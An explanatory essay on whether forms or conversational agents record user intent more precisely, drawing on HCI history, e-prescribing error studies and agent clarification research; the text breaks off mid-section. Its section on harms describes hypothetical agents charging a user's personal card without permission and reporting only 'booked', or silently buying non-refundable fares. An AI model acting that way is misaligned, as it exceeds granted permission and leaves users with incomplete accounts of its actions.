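# Forms, conversation and the precision of user intent

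## What does it take to specify an intent?

A user interface is the part of a computer system through which a person gives instructions and sees their effect. Most people have long given instructions through structured interfaces, which are forms, menus and controls that fix in advance which choices the user makes. A conversational interface takes requests in free text or speech. It is now often connected to an agent, software that chooses and carries out actions on a user's behalf, so one typed line can result in a booked flight or a sent payment. Whether instructions lose precision when users move from forms to conversation is a question for human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, and more recently for AI alignment research.

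A user's intent is what the user wants done, including limits the user would insist on if asked. People rarely state these limits. Someone who asks for a train ticket, for example, probably won't say that it must cost less than a week's wages. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, similarly defines intent as the condition that the system's result must meet for the user to get what they want. Several outcomes may meet that condition, and others may fit the user's words but fail to meet it.

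### An action as a list of details

Before software can buy a ticket, it needs a value for the date, departure, class and fare. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) represents an agent's action in this form, as a tool (such as a function that buys tickets) plus a value for each of the tool's parameters. A request fully specifies an intent when every list of values that fits both the request and what the listener already knows would be acceptable to the user.

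Suppose a user types "Get me a ticket to Leeds on Friday morning" to an agent that knows nothing about them except their home station.

| Detail | Options left | Bits | Why it is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which Friday | 2 | 1.0 | "Friday" may mean this week's or next week's |
| Which train | 5 | 2.3 | "Morning" covers five departures |
| Class | 2 | 1.0 | Not mentioned |
| Fare type | 2 | 1.0 | Not mentioned |
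| Single or return | 2 | 1.0 | Not mentioned |

The options multiply to 80 possible purchases. Information theory measures this uncertainty in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits equally likely possibilities in half. If all 80 purchases are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 80, or about 6.3 bits, and an agent that guessed at random would have a 1 in 80 chance of buying the right ticket.

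A request is underspecified when, even with its context, it does not settle which action the user wants. This one is underspecified in two ways. It is ambiguous, because "Friday" can be read in more than one way, and it has missing information, because the user did not give the class, the fare type, the exact departure, or whether the ticket is single or return. Ambiguity accounts for one bit and missing information for the other 5.3.

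Context can remove much of this. She and colleagues stress that the same request may be underspecified in one setting and clear in another. If the user's calendar shows a meeting in Leeds this Friday, the date is settled and 40 purchases remain. If only two of the five trains arrive in time, 16 remain. If a record of past trips shows that all were in standard class, 8 remain, or 3 bits. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta for designing agents, defines personalisation roughly as the agent working out what the user means without having to ask.

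Past behaviour makes a value likely but doesn't settle it. If the traveller picks standard class 95% of the time, the doubt about class falls from 1 bit to about 0.29. (The general formula is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the options.) An agent that always assumes standard class will still be wrong on one trip in twenty. The risk of error also grows with the number of details assumed. If an agent fills in five details by default, and each default independently has a 90% chance of being right, the whole ticket is right only 59% of the time.

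An agent does not need to ask about every detail a user leaves open. Ram and colleagues distinguish three situations: the user may be happy with any reasonable choice, may have a preference but not have stated it, or may not yet have a preference and will form one on seeing the alternatives. If a traveller does not care which morning train they take, the number of purchases to tell apart falls by a factor of five, to 16. A traveller who has never thought about refunds has no hidden preference for an agent to infer, and may form one only on learning that the refundable fare costs £30 more. A prompt printed in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar test. It instructs the agent's language model to consider whether a real user would be content with any valid option, and to report substantial uncertainty where the user probably has an unstated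 preference.

When a detail does matter, the agent can ask the user a clarification question before acting, or it can make a silent assumption, filling in the detail without telling the user. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate a question's value as the uncertainty about the user's goal before the question minus the average uncertainty after the answer. By that measure, "Which of the five trains?" is worth 2.3 bits and "Which Friday?" is worth 1 bit. The measure ignores stakes, so it values a bit about the fare type the same as a bit about the departure, even though the first may be worth £60 to the traveller and the second nothing.

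### What a form settles and what it has no room for

A booking form for the same journey would have five fields. The user must fill in each one or accept its preset value, so when they press "Buy", only one of the 80 possible purchases remains and the software has not had to guess. A traveller can still overlook a preselected "single", even though the form displays it.

The figure of 80 makes the form look better than it is, however, because it counts only the purchases that the form's designer thought to list. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a position paper on aligning agents with their users, gives the example of a traveller who answers an agent's proposed flight with "JFK is fine if it saves at least $100." This instruction is precise and easy to say, but an ordinary booking form has fields for airport and price and none for a trade-off between them, so the traveller has to run two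 searches and compare the prices. Forms often also have no field for a wish to sit near a colleague, or to hold off if a strike goes ahead.

Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, described the general trade-off before web forms existed. Designers can make expected tasks easy to specify by matching an interface closely to them, but the interface then becomes less general. In the extreme case, "outside that specialized domain, nothing can be done." They added that people who get used to a system's terms may come to think in them, so that some intentions never arise. A form's record of what its users chose may therefore look complete partly because using the form has shaped what they want.

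### The gulf of execution

Hutchins and colleagues use the term gulf of execution for the distance between a person's goals and the terms in which a system accepts instructions. To cross it, the person forms an intention, finds an expression in the system's language that has that meaning, and then produces the expression by typing, clicking or speaking. The gulf of evaluation is the work of then reading the system's output and judging whether it meets the goal. An interface can be tested on the gulf of execution by asking whether users can say what they want in its language at all, and whether they can say it concisely. A form often fails the first test, while a sentence nearly always passes both because people can say almost anything in a few words.

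One way to narrow both gulfs is direct manipulation, in which the user acts on visible objects through quick, reversible steps and sees the effect at once, as when dragging a file into a folder. Hutchins and colleagues contrast this with conversational interfaces, where the user describes a world and an intermediary acts on it out of sight. In a well-known 1997 debate, researchers argued over which of the two should shape software. Hutchins and colleagues thought direct manipulation was poorly suited to some tasks, such as repetitive jobs, which are better done with a script, and operations on whole classes of objects. No interface can make up for a user's ignorance of the subject. A traveller who does not know what an off-peak fare is will have trouble both filling in a form and describing the ticket they want in a sentence.

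An agent narrows the user's side of the gulf of execution by taking over the work of turning "a ticket to Leeds" into five definite values, but mistakes in that work are harder for the user to see. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) describes the same shift, from invoking operations to describing outcomes. It therefore splits the gulf of execution into agreeing on what the AI should do and steering how it does it. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) adds that people who state a goal directly to a language model skip the planning they would do if they carried out the task themselves, and may never form a clear intention. Filling in a form forces a little of that planning, an advantage that a count of fields would not capture.

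### Grounding

Human conversation is just as underspecified, but it mostly works, partly because speakers establish that they understand each other. This process is called grounding. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) divide each contribution to a conversation into a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. Silence is weak evidence, so people look for positive signs such as a nod, an "uh huh", continued attention, or a reply that makes sense only if the listener understood.

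Speakers and listeners aim for understanding "sufficient for current purposes", so they put in more effort when they need more accuracy. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time. In another exchange, a man gives his address as forty-nine Skipton Place, the listener repeats "forty-one", and the man corrects it. He could catch the error because the listener repeated the number instead of just saying "okay".

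Computers have often acknowledged commands with a plain "okay" or less. Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, describes a user who copies two files to "public", believing it to be a folder. No such folder exists, so the system saves the first file under the name "public" and then overwrites it with the second. It shows only its usual prompt after each command, and the user discovers the problem later. Every command was well formed, and the system carried out each one exactly. Brennan argues that direct manipulation succeeds because it supports grounding by always keeping objects in view and showing each effect immediately. On that account, a conversational interface could do as well if it gave equally good evidence of how it had interpreted a request.

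Designers have several ways to supply such evidence. In explicit confirmation, the system states its understanding and waits for a yes or no: "A standard single to Leeds this Friday at 8.15. Is that right?" In implicit confirmation, the system mentions its understanding in passing and continues unless corrected: "Looking at trains for this Friday. Would you like a return?" In an approval prompt, the agent asks the user to allow or refuse one action it has proposed, such as a payment of £42. The prompt may show very little of how the agent interpreted the original request. All three depend on the user's attention, so they are vulnerable to habituation, the fall in attention to a prompt as it is repeated.

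### Why specification belongs to alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems produce the outcomes people intend without harmful side effects. Terry and colleagues point out that a system cannot produce the intended outcome unless it correctly identifies that outcome, and that users seldom describe what they want completely and correctly. Their example is the request "Write a TODO app", which leaves out the programming language, the platform and the features.

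They call the remedy specification alignment. The user gives a specification or the system infers one, the user checks that the system's interpretation matches, and the two refine it until the match is good enough. The quality of the work is a separate matter, since an image generator may produce a flawless photograph that omits something the user asked for. She and colleagues likewise define misalignment as any action that deviates from what the user intended, even without malice. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request and the agent pays it, though the user might have wanted it to refuse or just report back.

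Calling this an alignment problem, rather than just a usability problem, seems justified because better training can leave it unsolved. A perfectly obedient agent that buys one of the 79 wrong tickets has followed its instruction. Long and Chilton partly agree with the usability view. They write that their field has studied closely related problems for decades, and that what has changed is the scale, opacity and independence of the systems. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) makes a related point about testing, that scores for single responses do not show whether a model can resolve an unclear request with its user.

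Terry and colleagues consider it impractical to settle everything first when mistakes are easy to correct, as when a programmer can glance at suggested code and discard it. They want the check to come before the action when the action is costly, affects safety or cannot be undone.

### Three separate harms

Moving from forms to requests could cause harm through ambiguity, unstated assumptions and weakened consent, where the user's agreement covers only part of what the agent does. These problems often occur together, but each can occur alone.

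When the agent notices that "Friday" has two readings and asks which one the user meant, the request is ambiguous, but the agent hasn't assumed anything or acted without permission. The harm is the delay, during which a cheap fare might sell out.

A silent assumption can occur on its own. Suppose the user names the exact train and adds, "Choose whatever fare you think best." The agent buys a non-refundable ticket and reports only "Booked." The request was unambiguous, and the user had delegated the choice of fare. But the user does not know that the ticket is non-refundable, and may not find out until the meeting is rescheduled.

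Consent can be weakened without either of the other two problems. In a case that Long and Chilton describe, a user asks an agent to book a conference flight. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent pays with the user's saved personal card and says only that the flight is booked. The agent has treated permission to book as permission to choose who pays. This case also involves a silent assumption, because the agent doesn't mention the card. If the agent instead announced that it was charging the personal card, but didn't wait for an answer, the assumption would no longer be silent, but the user still wouldn't have agreed. What the law requires for a request to count as consent is a separate question.

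Forms can have all three problems. A date entered as 04/05 may mean April or May, a website may assign a seat without showing it, and people tick boxes under terms they have not read. The problems also need different remedies. *GIST-CMTF* (2026), a method for deciding which tools an agent may use at each step, treats an ambiguous goal, a missing item and a missing permission as distinct conditions, each with its own clarifying step. Asking about the date does not resolve a problem with the payment card. An approval prompt before every step might expose each assumption, but a user who has already clicked "allow" twenty times may no longer be reading the prompts.

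## What did the debate over direct manipulation and agents settle?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982. Pattie Maes founded the group at MIT's Media Laboratory that built software agents. In January and March 1997, they debated whether people should keep operating software themselves or hand tasks over to it. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

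Neither Shneiderman nor Maes was defending conversation. Shneiderman thought natural language had failed commercially, and Maes said most agents did not use it. Their points about control and responsibility still apply when someone types a request to an agent. Other people made the arguments for and against using natural language.

### Shneiderman: show the options and let people choose

Shneiderman opened with demonstrations, including FilmFinder, which shows about 1,500 films as coloured dots placed by year and popularity. Users move a slider to remove films that are too long and press buttons to show only drama or action. Titles appear once fewer than 25 films remain. The display updates within a tenth of a second, so a user who drags a slider too far sees the mistake and drags it back. FilmFinder is in effect a form that shows the consequence of each answer before the user commits to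 anything.

Another display plotted 4,700 young offenders in Maryland by age and by the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and the plot showed that many cases had taken longer. It also contained odd lines that Shneiderman's team took for a bug. Clicking on them showed a group of people whom police had brought in on the same day, in one county, for possessing narcotics. Shneiderman said it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that people see at a glance. The officials could not have requested this one either, since they did not know it was there.

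Shneiderman argued from such examples that people feel in control when they can see the objects they are working on, predict what an action will do and reverse it, and that people who feel in control accept responsibility for the result. He called responsibility the central issue of the debate. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he also complained that promoters of agents usually avoided the question of who is responsible for failures, and that their designs rarely let users monitor what an agent was doing.

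However, a person can feel entirely in control of an interface and still get the wrong result, for example by submitting a form with the wrong date.

*Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) collects the position statements for the March debate. They include Shneiderman's remark most relevant to free-text requests, in which he doubted "that user intentions are so easily determined or that vague statements are usually effective."

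### Maes: there is too much to do by hand

Maes described a software agent as a program that knows its user's habits and interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as the user's interests change. She argued that people would need such programs because computing had changed. Twenty years earlier, a computer held only what its owner had put there. The web changed constantly and nobody had organised it, so no designer could draw an overview of it. Its users could not program a video recorder, and they had more and more to keep track of. She said people have to delegate once their workload passes a certain point. A better interface would not solve this, because there are some jobs people do not want to do at all, just as Maes would not repair her own car engine even if it had a perfect interface.

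Most of Maes's agents only made suggestions. Letizia recorded the pages its user visited, extracted common keywords, and followed links from the current page to find others on the same subjects. Firefly recommended films. Users did not have to put a request into words, so the agents could not misread one, although they could still guess wrongly about what someone liked. When an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, Maes replied that she had concentrated on problems where mistakes, such as suggesting an unwanted web page, do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that are always right.

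Kasbah's agents, by contrast, bought and sold second-hand goods for their users. In Maes's example, the user wants to sell a U2 album, asks $12 at first, will accept $9, allows two months, and wants the agent to hold its price until near the end. Maes described this as telling the agent what to do, but the instructions would fit a form with five fields: item, opening price, lowest price, deadline and bargaining style. So her agents that guessed what people wanted made suggestions, while the agent that could commit someone to a sale worked from explicit limits. This answers much of Shneiderman's objection to vague goals, though neither debater pointed it out.

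Maes accepted that delegation means giving up some control. She tells a mechanic which part of the car to fix and does not mind how, as long as the work is more or less satisfactory and saves her time. Her example is persuasive for details that don't matter to the customer, such as which spanner the mechanic uses, but the customer may care a great deal about a £900 replacement part.

### The autofocus camera

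At the March debate, Maes suggested that an autofocus camera is a sort of agent. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, was photographing the event with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and Shneiderman later found that almost all the slides were too blurred to use. The camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre of the frame. Wexelblat did not know this and had pointed it at the stage in general, so it had focused on the poster in the background.

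The camera judged distances for Wexelblat, but he needed to know how it chose its subject, which someone focusing by hand does not. People also blur photographs when focusing by hand, but they know which object they were trying to focus on. Wexelblat had no indication that the camera had picked the poster. A traveller whose agent books the wrong Friday is in much the same position, because the traveller did not know that the agent takes "Friday" to mean the nearest one.

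Shneiderman divided the responsibility for the blurred photograph. He accepted some himself for not instructing Wexelblat, and thought some might belong to Wexelblat as the direct user and some to the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback. The example was candid, because he held that good interfaces make responsibility clear, and here three parties could be blamed.

### What the two agreed on

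In her combative written statement, Maes predicted that direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation." But in the transcript she called it a misconception that agents are an alternative to direct manipulation. She said an agent works through the same application as its user, so the application still needs good controls, and the user must be able to bypass the agent. On one slide, she named understanding and control as the two main problems in designing an agent. Shneiderman said he might have written that slide himself.

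He also conceded "half a point" on software that adapts. He accepted that adaptive algorithms could work out of sight, as they do in a car engine, provided that what the user sees stays predictable. Maes agreed that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible, and imagined a version of FilmFinder in which an agent highlights films the user might like.

Shneiderman and Maes largely agreed about speech. Shneiderman argued that speaking a command takes up short-term memory that people need for solving problems, while pointing interferes less. Maes said that speech carries little information per second and "a lot of ambiguity", and that recognition systems often failed on her accent. Both wanted to reserve it mainly for situations such as driving, when people's hands are busy. Maes also held that people should take responsibility for their agents, as they do for other software.

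Maes attributed the remaining disagreement to subject matter, since Shneiderman designed for professionals with well-organised data and she designed for untrained people on a disorderly web. Booking a train falls between the two, because the timetable is orderly but the traveller has no training. The debate also did not produce a rule for when an agent should act on a guess and when it should ask the user. Eric Horvitz attempted one two years later.

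### Dijkstra's case against natural language

In *On the Foolishness of "Natural Language Programming"*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) had already attacked the idea of instructing machines in ordinary language. He argued that communicating across an interface is itself work, and that changing the interface can add work for both the person and the machine. He was responding to the hope that life becomes easier for people when the machine carries more of the burden, which assumes that the two divide a fixed amount of work.

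Dijkstra's more lasting argument is about mistakes. A formal text has to satisfy a few simple rules, which exclude a great deal of nonsense. Programming languages had improved on machine code because many silly slips now produced an error message instead of a wrong answer. Ordinary language lacks this protection. Its "naturalness", he wrote, comes down to the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious." He took support from the history of mathematics, which in his account stalled while it was verbal and advanced once people such as Vieta and Descartes designed symbols that let schoolchildren do what once took a genius.

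A booking form offers the same protection when it rejects 31 June, or a return journey that precedes the outward one. This protection is limited, since both copy commands in Brennan's example were well formed. Dijkstra was also writing about programs, which have to work for inputs the programmer has not seen, whereas a ticket needs only a few details.

Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in people's native languages would be as difficult to make as to use. People have since made them, so his argument from difficulty is no longer convincing. His argument about mistakes holds up better, because a fluent sentence with two readings triggers no error message unless someone has designed the system to look for the second reading.

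### Nielsen: outcomes instead of steps

The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen welcomed, with reservations, the change that Dijkstra had warned against. *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (Nielsen, 2023) divides the history of interfaces into three periods. In the first, people submitted a batch of instructions and collected the result later, often the next morning. From about 1964, they gave one command at a time and could check the result before giving the next. Clicking an icon belongs to this second period, since a click is also a command. In the third, that of generative AI, people state the outcome they want and leave the steps to the software.

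Nielsen observes that users who work command by command do not need a complete goal at the start, because they can reassess after every result. Someone who states an outcome cannot reassess along the way, and may find an error harder to correct without knowing how the software produced it. But Nielsen also notes that command-based software does exactly what users tell it to do, and a confusing design often leads them to give the wrong command.

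Nielsen also thought half the population of rich countries probably could not write well enough to get good results from 2023 chatbots. Willison (2024) links to a later article in which Nielsen calls this the "articulation barrier". Nielsen bases the estimate on literacy research and cites no trial in which people wrote requests and received results. Poor readers also struggle with forms, because they have to understand the labels and instructions, so literacy figures alone can't show which interface would work worse for them.

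The usual reply to such worries is that ordinary words let people ask for things no menu offers. Nielsen gives a good example. He asked an image generator for the cover of a pulp science-fiction magazine, with a cowboy in a space suit on an airless planet under two red moons. It produced four candidates in a few seconds. He estimates that an illustrator using Photoshop in 2021 would have needed hundreds of commands to make a similar image.

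But he was not happy with the space suits. He had not specified their style, so the generator had chosen one. He could always discard the picture and try again.

Travel requests need more detail. In a later article, *Intent by Discovery*, Nielsen calls "Plan my Chicago trip" underspecified unless the AI also knows the budget, which meetings cannot move, and whether it may buy tickets or only prepare options. In 2023 he expected future systems to combine stated outcomes with commands and graphical controls, which is close to the position Shneiderman and Maes had reached.

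### What the early experiments measured

Researchers were comparing natural language with other interfaces well before the 1997 debate, often by having people retrieve information from a database. *A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval* (Jarke, Turner and colleagues, 1983) describes an unusually realistic study in which eight paid participants answered real questions from staff about the alumni and donors of New York University's graduate business school. One group first learned a system that accepted a limited form of English, and the other first learned SQL, a formal query language still in wide use. After about six weeks, the groups swapped. The participants worked on 87 tasks and submitted 1,081 queries.

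| Measure | English | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved essentially correctly | 17.1% | 44.2% |
| The same, after the swap only | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Words and symbols per query | 10.6 | 34.2 |
| Queries per task | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| Minutes per task | 120 | 108 |
| Queries essentially correct | 22% | 46% |
| Queries correct or correctable | 76% | 57% |

English queries were less than a third as long as SQL queries, but people needed over 50% more of them, so they saved no time. When an English query failed, the system usually didn't show which words had caused the problem. Participants tended to rephrase the query without knowing whether that would help, whereas those using SQL more often tried the same query again. All eight participants preferred SQL. One reason they gave was that it behaved predictably, while an English query that had worked might fail after a slight rewording.

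Jarke and colleagues considered the results after the swap more realistic, because bugs had severely impaired the English system for most of the first six weeks. But three of the eight participants produced all of the successful English solutions across the study, and one of them produced more than half.

The last row of the table reverses the ranking. Judges rated three quarters of the English queries as right or close enough to be corrected, against 57% of the SQL queries. The researchers warn that this score depends on what one assumes a good natural language system could correct. Still, it suggests that many participants said roughly what they wanted and the software failed to interpret it. Current language models can interpret far more than a system with about 800 grammar rules, so the 17% figure is weak evidence of how precisely people express themselves.

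SQL is also a poor proxy for a form. Participants took classes in it, and typing errors spoiled about 31% of their SQL queries. Choosing from a list would prevent most such errors.

English and SQL performed more closely in the laboratory. In one experiment from the same project, 71% of English queries were essentially correct, against 67% for SQL; in another, the figures were 45% and 53%. Restricted English did better than menus in a 1989 experiment by Napier and colleagues, which Long (1994) describes in the review *Natural Language as an Interface Style*. Significantly more of the people using English solved the spreadsheet problems they were given, and their lead grew with experience, although Napier's team cautioned against extending the result to harder problems or other applications. *A Comparison of Linear Keyword and Restricted Natural Language Data Base Interfaces* likewise found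 that novices wrote queries significantly better in restricted natural language than in a keyword language.

Most of these experiments measured whether people got the right answer, which depends on both the user's precision and the software's competence. Long also describes a 1986 experiment that measured precision more directly. Participants typed requests for graphs in their own words, and a hidden person played the part of the computer. Those who saw each request translated into a formal command soon adopted the command's wording and wrote significantly fewer ambiguous requests than those who saw no translation.

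In *Building Usable Menu-Based Natural Language Interfaces To Databases*, Thompson, Ross and colleagues combined menus with a natural language system so that the system could interpret every query. However, people using such a design can say only what the menus contain.

### Claims that experiments could test

In his closing statement, Shneiderman urged researchers to stop arguing over which system was friendlier or more natural and to report on real users doing real tasks. Several of the claims in the dispute can be tested this way. Researchers could test his doubt about vague statements by establishing what each person wants, recording what the person types, and checking whether the person would accept the resulting action. They could test Nielsen's claim about writing by having the same people express the same need in both a form and a sentence. To test Dijkstra's claim, they could count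 unnoticed mistakes separately from those that produce an error message.

Other claims are partly about values. An experiment can show whether people feel responsible for what an agent does, but not whether they should. It can also show what people lose when they give up control to save an hour, but not how much control they should be willing to give up.

Each such test compares one particular form with one particular chatbot, and a badly designed example of either can lose to a good example of the other. Wixon and Good (1987), in *Interface Style and Eclecticism*, pointed out that real products mix styles, and reported finding command, menu and iconic systems at every level of usability.

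## Which records what people want more accurately, a form or a conversation?

Hospitals have measured the errors made with forms in unusual detail. In electronic prescribing, a doctor orders a medicine through a structured form, usually by choosing the drug, dose, route and frequency from lists. Pharmacists can later compare the orders with patients' records and count the mistakes. Because these systems replaced paper, studies have also compared them with handwritten prescriptions.

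Some prescribing errors are bad decisions that the form records correctly, such as ordering penicillin after forgetting about the patient's allergy. In others, the form fails to record what the doctor wanted, as when a doctor means to order one drug and clicks on another. Most studies count both, so their totals overstate how often forms misrecord intent.

### Wrong picks and unchanged defaults

Of the 23 prescribers who took part in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, 18 mentioned picking the wrong item from a drop-down list. Sometimes they clicked the drug just above or below the one they wanted. The software also suggested names after they typed a few letters, and it was easy to accept the wrong one.

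In *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)*, doctors ordered methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, instead of the antipsychotic methotrimeprazine, and ethamsylate, a treatment for bleeding, instead of the tuberculosis drug ethambutol. Pharmacy staff thought these mix-ups very unlikely in handwriting, because the drugs are so different. That seems right, since a doctor has to think of a drug's name to write it, but can choose one from a list by clicking in roughly the right place. An order for methotrexate is well formed, so it is not the kind of nonsense that Dijkstra said formal systems exclude.

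*Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* (Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) followed an Australian children's hospital for four years after it introduced electronic prescribing. Pharmacists reviewed 35,322 orders and found 1,315 errors that could have caused at least moderate harm. They attributed 428 of these, about a third, to the design or use of the software, a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 orders. The rate was 1.49 in the first ten weeks, 0.87 after a year and 1.11 after four years, which was not significantly lower than at the start. Unfamiliarity with the system can therefore explain only part of the problem.

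The most common cause was a change in working routine. For example, doctors ordered a drug without first checking the updated list of the patient's current drugs. Many of these doctors presumably got the order they intended. Selection and editing errors are closer to misrecorded intent. In one editing error, a doctor chose a ready-made order for an intravenous anti-sickness drug and changed the route to oral, but left in the instruction to infuse it over 15 minutes. Raban and colleagues note that selection errors were the most common type in an earlier study of two adult hospitals.

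Five years after the system's introduction, the pharmacists entered all 428 faulty orders into a test copy of it. The software blocked only 10 outright. It offered guidance or a warning that should have prevented another 130, if doctors had used it as intended.

Defaults cause a different kind of error. Many systems propose a complete order as soon as the doctor selects a drug, and the doctor may accept it without meaning to. In *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, a qualitative study of doctors and pharmacists, one physician estimated that 30–40% of pharmacists' messages concerned doses that differed from the system's standard dose. Staff reported the problem particularly on admissions wards, where doctors record what a patient already takes and the standard dose may be irrelevant. An unchanged default resembles an assumption that an agent makes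 without telling the user, except that the default is visible on the form.

Error rates also depend heavily on the particular form. I.M. Matters (2011), a magazine for internal-medicine doctors, reports a study of outpatient prescribing systems in which the share of prescriptions with errors ranged from 5.1% to 37.5%. *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* reports a randomised test in which prescribers made errors in 34 of 120 orders with current practice and in 8 of 120 with a redesigned tool. The new tool tailored its options to the patient and the condition, so it may have improved some decisions as well as how they were recorded. Even so, how accurate a chatbot seems could depend on which of these forms a researcher compared it with.

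### When the list lacks the right option

Cochran, Klepser and colleagues (2014), in *From physician intent to the pharmacy label*, came closer than most to measuring how accurately a form records intent. They compared prescribers' notes with the electronic prescriptions they then sent. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education site, reports that the two disagreed in 1.7%, 0.6% and 3.9% of cases at three clinics. The pharmacy's label then differed from the electronic prescription in 4.2%, 0.9% and 1.5%. A note is an imperfect record of what a doctor wants, but the doctor writes it separately from the form, so comparing the two will usually reveal a slip in either.

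Most of the discrepancies arose with nonstandard dosage forms, for which the lists had no suitable option. The traveller who would accept JFK if it saved $100 had the same problem. A doctor who finds no suitable option can choose the nearest one, which is wrong, or explain in a free-text box. AHRQ PSNet's *From physician intent to the pharmacy label*, a US government agency's summary of the study, adds that errors often occurred when prescribers typed free-text instructions.

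A typed note can contradict the structured fields, which still hold a value. A doctor might select one tablet a day from the list but type two in the note. Palchuk, Fang and colleagues (2010), in *An unintended consequence of electronic prescriptions*, examined 2,914 electronic prescriptions that contained free text and found internal discrepancies in 16.1%. Of these discrepancies, 83.8% were potentially harmful. The 16.1% can't be applied to prescriptions in general, since doctors probably add notes mainly when the standard options don't fit.

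*A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists* likewise reports that pharmacists intervene most often because the directions for taking a medicine are inaccurate. A pharmacist who reads "one" in one place and "two" in another can see the contradiction and knows to telephone the doctor, but a wrong selection gives no such signal.

### Forms against handwriting

Handwritten prescriptions provide the nearest thing to a large comparison between free text and forms, although they aren't conversations with software. Each is a free-text request to a skilled reader who can ask questions.

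Forms usually produce fewer errors in total. Baysari and Raban (2019), in *The safety of computerised prescribing in hospitals*, conclude that computerised prescribing can greatly reduce error rates, although it introduces new errors, most often in selection. *The impact of health information technology on prescribing errors in hospitals*, a systematic review, covers 11 comparisons of paper with electronic systems that had no built-in clinical advice. The median odds ratio was 0.40, so the odds of an error were 60% lower with the electronic system.

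*Prescribing errors in children* reports that errors fell from 78.4 to 25.1 per 100 prescriptions after a hospital introduced structured order entry. Only about 39% of the earlier prescriptions were handwritten. Almost all of the improvement came from a category the study calls "dispensing", which fell from 1,452 errors to 305. There were 203 errors in choosing the dose both before and after, and errors in choosing the drug rose from 102 to 109. Because the number of prescriptions also rose, the rates of both fell slightly, but neither change was significant.

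*Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results at the Australian children's hospital. Procedural errors, such as incomplete or unclear orders, fell by about a third in the first 70 days, but clinical errors, such as a wrong drug or dose, did not change significantly. An earlier study of adult wards, *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* (Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues, 2012), found that the new systems caused 34.8% of all prescribing errors after their introduction. Clinical errors rose from 1.02 to 1.39 per admission, but would have fallen to 0.83 without the errors the systems caused.

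So forms seem much better at preventing missing information than at preventing wrong values, but they prevent missing information only if they require an answer. Medical Xpress (2011), a news site, reports that about 60% of the errors in the outpatient study involved missing information. The researchers suggested that the software should not let doctors complete a prescription until they had supplied the missing information.

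Conversational software could also ask for whatever is missing, so it doesn't necessarily share the weaknesses of handwriting. To settle the matter, researchers would need to have people give the same instructions through a form and through a current assistant. They have begun to run similar experiments.

### Students with and without an assistant

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) built a small content management system, the kind of software people use to publish posts and manage accounts. They added an assistant, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, that could carry out the same operations. Of the 73 undergraduates who took part, 23 had only the on-screen interface, 25 had both and could choose freely between them, and 25 had both but were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. All did the same 16 tasks, such as creating a post, updating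 a profile and deleting a user, in the same order.

The assistant saved students effort but not time. Those with only the screen clicked 9.99 times per task on average, those with a free choice 8.05 times, and those told to rely on the assistant 5.71 times. Their average times were 48.2, 51.9 and 46.6 seconds respectively, and these differences were not statistically significant.

The students made little use of the assistant, sending it an average of fewer than 0.4 messages per task. Some who were told to rely on it used it rarely or not at all. The groups therefore differed more in the tools they had than in how they worked, so their similar times don't show that delegating a task takes as long as doing it by hand.

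Dizon and colleagues expected students to use the assistant less for risky operations. But the students sent 0.386 messages per deletion task, about the same as for looking something up (0.391) or creating something (0.354), and more than for updating a record (0.250). The differences between operations were not significant. Individual habits explained much more of the variation in how often people used the assistant, about half of it.

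This is a reason to be cautious about agents, because users' reluctance may not prevent a misunderstood deletion. But the researchers call the result inconclusive, since students may have managed the risk by wording their deletion requests more carefully, which counting messages would not reveal. Also, no one risked losing a post they cared about.

The study measured speed and effort but could not count wrong values or unwanted actions, so it cannot show which interface was more accurate. The software ended a task when it received the correct operation or when the student pressed a button to give up. A student who created a post with the wrong title would apparently still have completed the task. If the assistant had also changed something else, the log would have recorded only a longer task. The application opened the relevant page after each action by the assistant so that students could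 check the result, but the published analysis doesn't report how often they found something wrong.

### Questions about a factory

Two studies from a group at the University of Pisa and Brunel University instead measured how accurately participants answered questions about a simulated factory when using either a dashboard of charts and tables or a chatbot that could search the same data. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so a current model might do better.

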